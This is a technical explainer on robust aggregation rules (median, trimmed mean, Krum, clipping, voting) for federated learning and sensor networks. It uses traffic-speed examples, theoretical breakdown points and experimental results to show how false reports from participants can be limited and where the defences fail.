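Every false report shifts a plain average in proportion to the size of its error, and I-SIG's queue estimate depended on a single distant car. Robust aggregation rules greatly reduce the influence of a small group of reports, without needing to identify who is lying.

### The rules applied to seven speeds

Suppose seven cars report their speeds on the same road. Five are honest and report 54, 57, 61, 63 and 65 km/h, a mean of 60. The other two lie and report 10 and 12, which lowers the mean of all seven to 46.

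The median is 57. It would still be 57 if the liars reported 1 and 2, because only the order matters. A model update is a long list of numbers, so the server usually takes the coordinate-wise median, which is a separate median for each position in the list.

The trimmed mean drops the f lowest and the f highest reports and averages the rest, where f is the number of liars the server is meant to withstand. With f = 2 it drops 10, 12, 63 and 65, and the remaining three average 57.3. It has to drop honest reports too, because the false reports could be at either end.

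The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For single numbers this is the ordinary median, so the result is again 57. For updates with several numbers, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), as if nobody had sent anything. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The server finds the geometric median by repeatedly computing a weighted average in which distant updates count for less.

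Clipping shortens every change larger than a limit τ (tau) to that limit before averaging. Suppose the map shows 50 km/h and τ is 5. The seven reports differ from the map by −40, −38, +4, +7, +11, +13 and +15. Clipping turns these into −5, −5, +4, +5, +5, +5 and +5, which average +2, so the map moves to 52. Centred clipping repeats the step, each time measuring the reports from the newest estimate, and settles at 57.3. In one step, a single liar can contribute at most τ divided by the number of cars, or about 0.7 km/h with seven cars.

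Krum keeps the one report that is closest to its neighbours:

1. For each report, find the n − f − 2 other reports nearest to it. With seven cars and two liars, that is three.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. Keep the report with the lowest total and discard the others.

The report of 61 has neighbours 2, 4 and 4 km/h away, so its squared distances total 36, the lowest of the seven. The report of 10 has one close neighbour, from the other liar, but the next two are honest reports more than 40 km/h away, and its total is over 4,000. Krum therefore outputs 61. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring reports, usually n − f of them. Here it averages the five honest reports and outputs 60.

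Neighbour averaging adjusts the reports before another rule combines them. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it, including itself. Each of the five honest speeds then becomes 60, and the two false ones become 38.8 because the five reports nearest to each include three honest ones. The median of the new list is 60.

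Majority voting keeps the participants' models separate and uses their most common prediction. If five models from honest participants predict ice and two poisoned models predict a dry road, the system predicts ice. The drawback is that the system must run every model for each prediction.

The table compares the rules on these lies and on a milder pair, where both liars report 52. The honest mean is 60.

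| Rule | Liars report 10 and 12 | Both liars report 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Median and geometric median | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Centred clipping (τ = 5) | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Krum | 61.0 | 54.0 |
| MultiKrum | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| Neighbour averaging, then median | 60.0 | 55.2 |

Against the milder lies, the plain mean comes closest to 60. The rules that did best against the crude lies now do worst, because they favour reports that are close together, and two reports of 52 are close to the honest report of 54. Robust rules limit the damage from the worst lies but can do slightly worse than the mean against mild ones.

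### What the rules need to know, and what they cost

The median and the geometric median work without an estimate of f, although they too fail once half the participants lie. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes only Krum and MultiKrum as needing an upper limit on the number of liars, but the trimmed mean and neighbour averaging described above need one too. Setting the limit too low can distort the result. If the server assumes one liar among the seven cars, the trimmed mean drops only 10 and 65 and is 49.4. If it assumes three, only the median is left, which is still a good estimate here but uses less of the honest data.

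Clipping needs a suitable limit τ instead. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight rules on three sets of medical records, each divided among four or six hospitals. The chosen limit was 0.03 for two of the sets and 1 for the third. A limit that suits one model can therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

Some rules also need a minimum number of participants. Krum's proof of resilience requires at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f liars, which means five for one liar and seven for two. Bulyan, which selects reports with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean, requires 4f + 3, or seven and eleven. A quiet street may well have only four cars on it, too few for either guarantee if one is lying. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that a server can still run Krum with four participants and f = 1,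 but without the guarantee. With four participants, the trimmed mean and the median are identical, since both average the two middle values.

Weighting reports by the amount of data behind them can undo the protection. In Malkani's collection of skin images, one of six hospitals held 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by data size was always that hospital's update, even when everyone was honest. When that hospital lied, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing, for most of the lies tested. Malkani recommends counting each participant equally when selecting updates and applying the weights only afterwards. The tests assumed that hospitals state their data sizes truthfully. A liar who exaggerates its data size, like the car that claimed 9,100 observations, could also take over a weighted median.

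Computation grows faster with the number of participants when a rule compares every pair of updates. For n updates of d numbers each, Allouah and colleagues report that computation grows like dn for the median, dn log n for the trimmed mean and dn² for Krum and neighbour averaging. A round with 1,000 participants has about 500,000 pairs. These growth rates ignore constant factors, and the rules can rank differently in measured time. In tests reported in *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum took about 7 milliseconds a round, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians took significantly longer.

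### How far liars can move a median

Suppose a share ε of the reports is false, and all the false ones are higher than the honest ones. Half of all reports lie below the median, and every one of those is honest. If q is the fraction of honest reports below the median, then

(1 − ε)q = 1/2, so q = 1/(2(1 − ε))

Without liars, q is 1/2. If 20% of cars lie by reporting high speeds, q is 0.625, so the median rises to the speed that 62.5% of honest cars are below. If they report low speeds instead, the median falls to the speed that 37.5% of honest cars are below. At ε = 1/2, q reaches 1, and no honest reports remain above the median to limit how far it rises.

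If honest reports follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each value of q corresponds to a fixed distance from the honest mean. The table compares these distances with the shift in a mean protected by a plausibility check, which rejects any report more than 3σ from the honest mean. The liars' best choice against this check is to report exactly 3σ too high, which shifts the mean by 3εσ.

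| Share of liars (ε) | Honest quantile the median reaches (q) | Shift of the median | Shift of the mean with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.14σ | 0.30σ |
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.32σ | 0.60σ |
| 30% | 0.714 | 0.57σ | 0.90σ |
| 40% | 0.833 | 0.97σ | 1.20σ |
| 45% | 0.909 | 1.34σ | 1.35σ |
| 49% | 0.980 | 2.06σ | 1.47σ |

If σ is 10 km/h, 20% liars can shift the median by 3.2 km/h and the mean with the check by 6 km/h. At 45% liars the two shifts are almost equal, and beyond that the mean shifts less. With a stricter limit of 2σ, the mean does better once about a third of participants lie, although the check then also rejects about 5% of honest reports.

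The plausibility check works only if the server knows the honest mean and σ, which are hard to estimate when traffic has just changed. The median needs neither, but liars can shift it without reporting anything unusual. If 20% of participants lie, false reports just 0.4σ above the honest mean move the median as far as absurd ones would, and the plausibility check would not catch them.

Collecting more reports doesn't reduce the expected shift if the share of liars stays the same. The shift is 0.32σ whether 100 cars report or 10,000, which puts a floor on the error.

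### A guarantee that does not assume a normal distribution

Real speeds are often not normally distributed, and model updates have many dimensions. Allouah and colleagues define a guarantee that covers any set of honest reports. Let S be a group of n − f participants, x̄ the mean of their reports xᵢ, and F the output of the rule. The rule has a robustness coefficient κ (kappa) if

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σᵢ∈S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

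for every possible set of reports and every choice of S. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the left side is the squared distance between the output and the honest mean, and the sum on the right gives the honest variance. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. The five honest speeds in the seven-car example have a variance of 16, so a rule with κ = 1 would have to stay within 4 km/h of their mean.

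No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The earlier example of ten cars, eight reporting 60 km/h and two reporting 10, shows why. If the two slow cars are lying, the honest reports don't vary, so the right side is zero and the rule must output exactly 60. If two of the fast cars are lying instead, the honest mean is 47.5 and the honest variance is 468.75, but the rule receives the same ten numbers and still outputs 60. Its squared error is 12.5², or 156.25, which is one third of the variance and matches the formula's value of 2/(10 − 4).

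The next table gives values of κ proved sufficient, calculated for 100 participants. A lower κ means a stronger guarantee. The formulas for the trimmed mean and median come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

| Rule | 10 liars | 20 liars | 40 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
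| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| MultiKrum | 2.6 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 7.8 | 17 |
| Median and geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |

MultiKrum had no such guarantee until Bareilles and colleagues proved one, although practitioners already preferred it to Krum. Several earlier experiments found it more robust and faster to train.

The table describes the worst arrangement of honest reports, and ordinary results can be much better. When speeds are normally distributed and 10% of participants lie, the squared shift of the median is about 0.02 times the variance, far below 5.1.

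Traffic moving at two speeds is close to the worst case for the median. Suppose 50 honest cars queue for an exit at 20 km/h while 50 others pass at 60 km/h, so the honest mean is 40. One liar who reports 60 gives that speed a majority, and the median becomes 60. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is 40.2. Applying neighbour averaging before the median turns the reports into 51 values of 40.4 and 50 values of 40, so their median is 40.4.

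Allouah and colleagues prove that neighbour averaging changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

(8f/(n − f)) (κ + 1)

Neighbour averaging greatly improves the median's guarantee when few participants lie. With 100 participants and one liar, the guaranteed value falls from about 4.1 to 0.4. With ten liars, it rises slightly from 5.1 to 5.4, though the actual error may still be smaller.

The coefficient also determines how well a model can learn. In the version of training that Allouah and colleagues analyse, each participant sends the gradient for all its data, and the server combines the gradients with a robust rule. At the end, the server keeps the model from the round in which the combined gradient was shortest. After T rounds, the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient at that model is at most

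4κG² + C/T

where G² is a limit on how much honest participants' gradients vary and C depends on the loss and the starting model. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first, which is the error floor. It disappears if all honest participants hold equivalent data.

### Tests with one lying hospital

Malkani's tests measured both the protection robust aggregation provides and its drawbacks. Each hospital took a turn as the liar, using flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and several subtler lies. The models were simple linear ones, partly because the study required 54,214 training runs.

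With one liar and equal weights, plain averaging lost an average of 8.8 points when predicting breast cancer survival, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. The score here is the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. For skin images, scored by accuracy averaged over lesion types, plain averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5.

Robust rules with equal weights, however, gave almost no protection when the task was diagnosing heart disease from the records of four hospitals. They ended at 64.1% to 65.0% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging. With so few hospitals, a rule that discounts one of them can also lose much of the honest data.

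Part of the loss in such tests comes from the absence of the liar's honest data rather than from the lie. Malkani separated the two by repeating the training without the lying hospital. When the largest skin-image hospital lied, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its honest images were missing, and only another 2.3 to 3.8 because of the lies. Plain averaging lost 8.5 points because of the lies. Without this comparison, the robust rules would have looked much less effective than they were.

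Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody lies. The table gives the scores with no liars, equal weights and a server set up to tolerate one liar.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer survival | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| MultiKrum | Too few hospitals | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
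| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | Too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Clipping barely worsened the model. Krum worsened it considerably because it keeps only one hospital's update in each round. In the breast cancer data, it chose the smallest region, with 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have by choosing all regions equally often.

### Tests with image classifiers

Results with more participants depend strongly on the type of lie. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, concludes that Krum, MultiKrum and both kinds of median work well against simple false updates, such as random noise or a reversed update. Updates that imitate the normal variation among honest participants are harder to counter. In a test described in *SpectralKrum*, where two liars sent reversed updates, the geometric median, MultiKrum and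 the trimmed mean all reached high accuracy.

In the shopping-record experiment by Mouri and colleagues, when 20% of participants lied, the model lost much less accuracy with the median than with plain averaging, but it was still badly damaged.

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) found much less benefit from the geometric median. When 20% to 30% of participants lied, both the geometric median and plain averaging stayed above 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, so there was little damage for a robust rule to prevent. At 40%, the geometric median was less accurate than plain averaging, at about 88% compared with 93%, which shows that a robust rule can be worse than none when liars approach half the participants.

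In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested neighbour averaging with 17 participants who trained a model to read handwritten digits. Four of the participants were liars, and the honest ones held very different mixes of digits. Without liars, the model reached 98% accuracy. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five kinds of lie.

| Rule | Alone | After neighbour averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
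| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Neighbour averaging raised every rule's lowest score but didn't help against every lie. Against one lie, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. These scores are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so an operator who kept the final model could have done worse.

The trimmed mean's 27% is surprising because the method has the strongest guarantee in the earlier table when few participants lie. That guarantee limits the error relative to the variance among honest participants, which was very large here. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analysing average cases rather than worst cases might explain why neighbour averaging helps the trimmed mean so much in practice.

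### Two hundred honest trees against one hundred

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (September 2026) tested majority voting in a system that detects attacks on computer networks. They simulated three participants, each of which trained 100 decision trees, which classify traffic by answering a series of simple questions about it. One participant flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels before training. The server then collected all 300 trees and let them vote on whether traffic was harmless.

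The shared system was 99.96% accurate without false labels, and adding them never changed its accuracy by more than 0.02 percentage points. The 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues call this voting rule federated averaging in one table, but the server averaged no parameters, and they expect plain averaging to do worse.

This was an easy test of voting, because the system was almost perfect at the task and honest trees rarely disagreed. Even if all 100 poisoned trees had voted for the wrong answer, they would have needed at least 51 of the 200 honest trees to form a majority. On a harder task, where a quarter of honest trees are often wrong, the same liar could change many results.

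The liar's own group of trees was also still 84% accurate with 60% of its labels flipped. This is odd, because flipping more than half the labels at random should make a flexible model wrong more often than right, and the paper doesn't explain it. The results come from a single simulation run with three participants, so they are weak evidence of how voting would perform against a more damaging lie or two liars working together.

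## Where robust aggregation fails

### When half the reports are false

No aggregation rule can withstand liars who make up half of the participants. Suppose ten cars report the traffic speed on a road, five giving 60 km/h and five giving 10 km/h. Either the road is clear and the slow reports are false, or it is jammed and the fast reports are false. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a rule that uses nothing else gives the same answer. An answer of 35 km/h is wrong by 25 km/h whichever group is lying, and any other answer is further off in one of the two cases. The error grows with the gap between the groups. Model parameters have no natural range, so liars can make that gap as large as they like.

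Peng and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that once half of all participants lie, no rule that treats participants alike can keep its error in proportion to the differences between honest participants. The honest participants agree perfectly in both cases, so the error would have to be zero. A server with its own roadside camera could tell the two cases apart, but only because the camera supplies information from outside the reports.

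The same limit applies to yes-or-no reports. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013), a server is "blind" when the reports no longer carry any information about the truth, and the smallest share of liars that can blind it is one half. A sequel, *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014), gives a more general formula. If liars change "yes" to "no" with probability a, and "no" to "yes" with probability b, the server is blind when

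ε = 1/(a + b)

Liars who reverse every report have a = b = 1, so they need to be half of the participants to blind the server. If they reverse only 80% of their reports, they need to be 62.5%. If they always answer "no", a is 1 and b is 0, so they can't blind the server unless everyone is a liar.

That last result is consistent with the icy-road example, where liars who always reported "no ice" changed the prediction at 44%. They succeeded because the model predicted ice only when more than half the reports were of ice. If the liars' behavior were known, the server could lower that threshold and still tell icy roads from dry ones.

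If 70% of participants reversed every report, a server configured for that could compensate by reversing all the reports it received. The liars can prevent this by reversing only about 71% of their reports, so that half of all reports are reversed and the server can extract no information from them. Liars can do this whenever they make up more than half of the participants.

*Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) shows that liars who don't know the truth must make up a larger share of participants to defeat aggregation when reports have more possible values. If each liar replaces its observation with one of the other values at random, the required share is 75% for four possible values and 90% for ten.

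Liars who know the truth need a smaller share. A liar who reverses its own sensor's reading sometimes tells the truth by accident, because the sensor was wrong. Suppose instead that the liars know whether the road is icy and always report the opposite. Let D be the rate at which honest cars report ice on icy roads, F the rate at which they report it on dry ones, and d the difference D − F. The share of reports that say "ice" is (1 − ε)D on an icy road and (1 − ε)F + ε on a dry one. The two are equal when

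ε = d/(1 + d)

For d = 0.8, the limit is 44%. With poorer sensors and d = 0.4, it falls to 29%.

*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an early proof that the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as sensors are added, but only if fewer than half of them lie. Recent theory has not changed this limit, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) again puts it at 50% for large networks.

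### The reports needed below one half

If fewer than half the participants lie, a server can recover the truth from enough reports, but the number it needs can be very large. Flipped reports multiply the margin between "yes" and "no" by 1 − 2ε, as shown earlier. The random error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of reports, so the server needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many reports to reach the same confidence as it would if no one lied.

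The table applies this to a simple majority vote in which honest reports are right 90% of the time. The last column gives a number of reports large enough to keep the chance of a wrong result at or below 1%. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and rather cautious bound, so fewer reports would often be enough.

| Share of liars (ε) | Margin that remains | Reports needed, relative to no liars | Reports that guarantee 99% |
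|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 15 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 | 23 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | 58 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 360 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 | 1,440 |

If 20 cars an hour use the road, collecting 23 reports takes a little over an hour and collecting 360 takes 18 hours, by which time the ice may have melted. A system that has to react quickly can therefore fail well before half the participants are liars.

### Honest participants who look like liars

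Robust rules can fail even when no participant lies. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which almost equal numbers of participants hold +1 and −1. With ten participants at +1 and eleven at −1, the mean is about −0.05, but Krum and both kinds of median return −1. These rules treat the largest group as representative, although no single participant here represents the rest.

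Experiments tested this on handwritten digits, once with similar data for every participant and once with very different data. In one experiment, 20 honest participants trained on a collection in which some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were equally common, but five of the 25 participants were liars who all copied one honest participant's updates. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

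| Rule | No liars, similar data | No liars, different data | 20% liars, similar data | 20% liars, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Even the scores of 80% to 90%, reached when no participant lied, correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. The rules discarded the updates from participants who held the rare digits.

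The copied updates did more harm, although each was a correct update for somebody's data. No check on the updates alone could have identified the liars, because an honest participant had sent the same numbers. The copies made one participant's data look six times as common as it was. This hardly affected the mean, but it often determined which updates the median and Krum favoured.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule. Averaging in groups of s cuts the variance to about 1/s, so the honest inputs to the rule look more alike. But one liar contaminates a whole group. If ten of 100 participants lie, they can contaminate up to 20% of the groups when groups have two members, and up to half when groups have five. Larger groups therefore protect unusual honest participants better but tolerate fewer liars.

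### How differences lower the breakdown point

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that differences between honest participants can also push the breakdown point itself below one half. They describe these differences with two numbers, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient that honest participant i computes and ḡ is the honest mean, the assumption is that

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

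for every possible model. When the model is as good as it can be for the honest participants as a whole, ḡ is zero, so G measures the disagreement that remains even then. B measures how much the disagreement grows as the model gets worse.

Suppose the model's speed estimate for one road is wrong. Half of the honest cars have driven there and send a gradient of 2 to correct it. The others have no data about the road and send 0. The mean and variance are both 1, so B² is 1. If the error doubles, the gradients become 4 and 0. The mean doubles too, but B² is still 1.

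Under this assumption, no training method can guarantee a limited error unless

ε < 1/(2 + B²)

With B² = 1, the breakdown point is one third. At that point, a third of the cars are lying, a third are honest and have data on the road, and a third are honest but have none. The server then receives equal numbers of opposing reports, as in the example of the ten cars. More generally, if a fraction s of honest participants have relevant data, B² is (1 − s)/s and the breakdown point is s/(1 + s), the share at which there are as many liars as honest participants with relevant data.

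The proof has a similar structure. It uses two equal-sized groups of participants whose data favour different models, and a third group whose data hardly favour either. Either of the first two groups could be the liars. The less the third group's data favour either model, the further apart the two models can be, and past the breakdown point this distance has no limit.

Allouah and colleagues also prove a minimum error floor. For n participants and f liars, the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model can't be guaranteed to be less than

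(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The table applies both results to 100 participants, ten of whom lie.

| Honest participants with relevant data | B² | Breakdown point | Minimum error floor with 10% liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50% | 0.031 G² |
| Half | 1 | 33% | 0.036 G² |
| A quarter | 3 | 20% | 0.050 G² |
| A tenth | 9 | 9% | No limit |

The earlier lower bound by Karimireddy and colleagues corresponds to B = 0. The breakdown point is then one half, and the floor is proportional to εG² when few participants lie. This floor exists because the server cannot be sure who is honest.

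The floor can disappear if one model suits all the honest participants, because G is then zero. This can happen when the model has enough parameters to fit all their data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite some liars, as long as the share of liars is small enough. A larger B lowers the share that training can tolerate.

Experiments support a lower breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest participants images of a single handwritten digit and added one to nine liars who reversed their updates. They tested neighbour averaging followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or one of the two medians, and all four combinations failed once more than a quarter of participants lied. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2.

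Training can still succeed with that share of liars when honest participants hold very different data. In another of their tests, it succeeded with three liars and seven honest participants, each of whom held one data point that differed from the others'. The task was to fit a straight-line relationship, and the error depends on the task as well as on the amount of disagreement.

The guarantees proved for existing rules also fall short of the theoretical limit. A rule has a guarantee only if κB² is below 1, where κ is the robustness coefficient introduced above. With ten liars among 100 participants, the best conceivable rule would tolerate B² up to 8, but the proved coefficients allow only about 1.2 for the trimmed mean, 0.4 for MultiKrum and 0.2 for the median. These are worst-case guarantees, so the rules may work at higher values of B². The same theory suggests that liars slow training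 as κB² approaches 1, though nobody has proved that this slowdown is unavoidable.

### Small lies that add up

As shown earlier, 20% of participants can shift the median by 0.32 standard deviations with reports that look normal. A map that starts from scratch every few minutes does not carry this shift forward, but a shared model starts each round from the result of the last one, so small shifts in the same direction can accumulate.

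As the model moves away from the right value, honest updates pull it back. Suppose σ is 1 km/h and liars raise the model's speed estimate for a road by 0.32 km/h each round. If honest updates correct a tenth of the error per round, the error levels off at 3.2 km/h. If they correct only a hundredth, it levels off at 32 km/h. Small lies therefore do the most harm where honest data correct the model slowly.

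Karimireddy and colleagues report that lies of this kind defeated most earlier robust rules, even when all honest participants held similar data. One remedy is to average each participant's updates over several rounds, a technique called momentum. Averaging reduces the random variation between honest updates, which makes false updates harder to disguise.

Momentum can't remove differences that persist from round to round. A car that drives only in the mountains will keep sending updates unlike those of a city car, however many of its updates are averaged. Larger batches of training examples have the same limitation, because they make each participant's update more precise without making it more like the updates of participants who hold different data.

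Participants can also lie only some of the time. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* considers sensors that behave honestly between lies to avoid detection, which makes their past reports a poor guide to whether the next one is honest.

### When the plain mean does better

A robust aggregation rule protects against liars by giving unusual updates less influence, so it loses information whenever an unusual update is honest. If the lies are limited in size, that loss can be greater than the harm the rule prevents. This is why the plain mean can be the better choice against false labels, as Peng and colleagues found.

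Their analysis compares two distances from the honest mean gradient: ξ, the largest for any honest participant's gradient, and A, the largest for any liar's. A liar who sends false updates can make A arbitrarily large, but one who only changes labels can't, as explained earlier for softmax regression. If each honest participant holds data from a single class, ξ is about as large as A. The liars' gradients then stand out no more than the honest ones, so a robust rule has little basis for telling them apart.

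The mean's error floor is proportional to ε²A², and no method that treats participants alike can do better than a constant times ε² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A and ξ are similar, the mean is therefore as good as any rule can be, apart from a constant factor. The trimmed mean's guaranteed floor is proportional to

ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)²

When the share of liars rises from 10% to 30%, this floor grows 36-fold, while the mean's grows only ninefold. Centred clipping's floor is proportional to εξ², so it grows more slowly, but it is higher than the mean's when few participants lie.

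In the experiments, ten participants trained small neural networks on handwritten digits, and one participant flipped some or all of its labels. Lower values of the parameter β make the participants' mixes of digits less similar. The table includes rules already described, plus FABA, which repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups the updates and discards the group that looks poisoned.

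| β | Liar's labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

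The mean was the best rule at β = 0.01 because the other rules had already lost 3 to 14 points before anyone lied. When the liar flipped all of its labels, the mean lost 9.5 points, more than the trimmed mean (7.5) or LFighter (5.2).

A milder lie can do more damage under a rule that discards suspected liars. At β = 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when the liar flipped every label. FABA did worse when the liar flipped only 60%, probably because the liar then stood out less and FABA sometimes discarded an honest participant instead.

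In further tests with two or three liars among the ten participants, the mean was still generally the best rule when each participant held data for only one digit. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when participants' data are different enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is no larger than the differences among honest participants.

The recommendation to use a plain mean is safe only if liars can't send false updates, since a single false update can set the mean to any value. The guarantee limits the mean's error for any share of liars below 100%, but the resulting model can still be useless. If most participants reverse every label in a yes-or-no task, the model learns the wrong answers.

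### Local majorities

Liars who make up a small share of all participants can still be the majority on a particular road. The table gives the chance that liars send more than half the reports about a road, assuming the liars are spread at random.

| Reports per road | 10% liars | 20% liars | 30% liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
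| 21 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

In a city with 2,000 roads and five reports on each, liars would control the median on about 17 roads if they made up 10% of participants, about 116 at 20% and about 326 at 30%. A route of 20 roads would have a 16% chance of including at least one road that liars control if 10% of participants lied, and a 70% chance if 20% did.

Liars who choose where to drive can gain a majority on many more roads than liars spread at random. Suppose 500 cars each report on one of 100 roads, five cars to a road, and 50 of them are liars. If the liars were spread at random, they would on average have a majority on about one road. If they split into groups of three and each group took a different road, they could have a majority on 16.

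The same sampling problem affects federated learning when the server picks only a few participants per round, as in Zheng and Li's mobile-network experiment. Using more reports per road or more participants per round reduces this risk, but a quiet road may not have enough cars to supply more reports.

### One liar on the way

When cars forward warnings to one another, liars can control most of the messages a driver receives without being a majority anywhere. *A Topological Approach to Secure Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2018) simulates a car that receives several copies of a message about a road hazard and must decide whether to believe it. The source is honest, but each car that relays the message may be a liar. The liars know the true message and always forward the opposite.

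One liar is enough to corrupt a whole path. A message that passes through h relays arrives intact with probability (1 − ε)ʰ, so half the paths are corrupt when

ε = 1 − 2^(−1/h)

This gives 21% for three relays, 13% for five and 7% for ten. With the 250-metre radio range in the simulation, a warning needs at least nine relays to travel 2.5 km. Half of nine-relay paths would contain a liar if the share of liars were 7.4%.

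In the simulation, the share of correct decisions fell as the share of liars rose, and reached zero beyond a threshold. After that, extra liars made little difference because nearly every path was already corrupt. The car did worse than guessing, which would have been right half the time, because it relied on messages that were consistently false.

The collapse to zero was partly due to the decision rules, which resolved conflicts between messages but accepted a message if all copies agreed. In the simulation, a hazard occurred only once in 1,000 cases. A car that distrusted the messages and always assumed the road was clear would have been right 99.9% of the time but would have missed every hazard. The share of correct decisions can be a misleading measure when hazards are rare.

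Chen and colleagues improved the decisions by considering the path each copy of a message took. If two copies passed through the same car, a single liar could have falsified both, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Their simpler rule sets aside cars that appear on the paths of both versions of the message. It then finds the smallest number of liars that could have produced each version and rejects the version that needs fewer. Both this rule and a more complex one beat majority voting, but neither avoided the collapse.

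Waiting for more copies also helped only up to a point. On a road with one car every 100 metres, waiting longer than 100 to 150 milliseconds improved the share of correct decisions by less than 5%.

In another kind of network, radios share their measurements to decide whether a frequency is free. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) cites work by Anand and colleagues, who found that the combined decision became highly unreliable once the share of radios reporting false measurements passed a threshold.

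### When nobody knows the share of liars

The best decision can depend on how many cars lie. Chen and colleagues give an example with seven separate paths. Three of them, with one, eight and 15 relays, report a hazard, and the other four, with six relays each, report a clear road. If hazards and clear roads are equally likely beforehand and fewer than about 9.2% of cars lie, it is better to decide that the road is clear, because a false "clear" would need at least four liars and a false hazard only three.

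If more than 9.2% of the cars lie, the better decision is that there is a hazard, because liars are common enough to be on all four of the six-relay paths, while the message that passed through a single car is still likely to be true. The better decision for the same seven messages therefore depends on the share of liars. The simpler rule doesn't use that share, so it always chooses "clear" here.

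Sybil identities make that share hard to estimate and cheap to raise. With h honest participants, a liar needs

hε/(1 − ε)

fake ones to reach a share of ε. Against 1,000 honest participants, that is 111 fakes for 10% and 1,000 for one half. On a road with five honest cars, five fakes are enough for one half. The fakes in the Ingolstadt simulation were well above that share on the targeted roads, although they made up few of the app's users overall.

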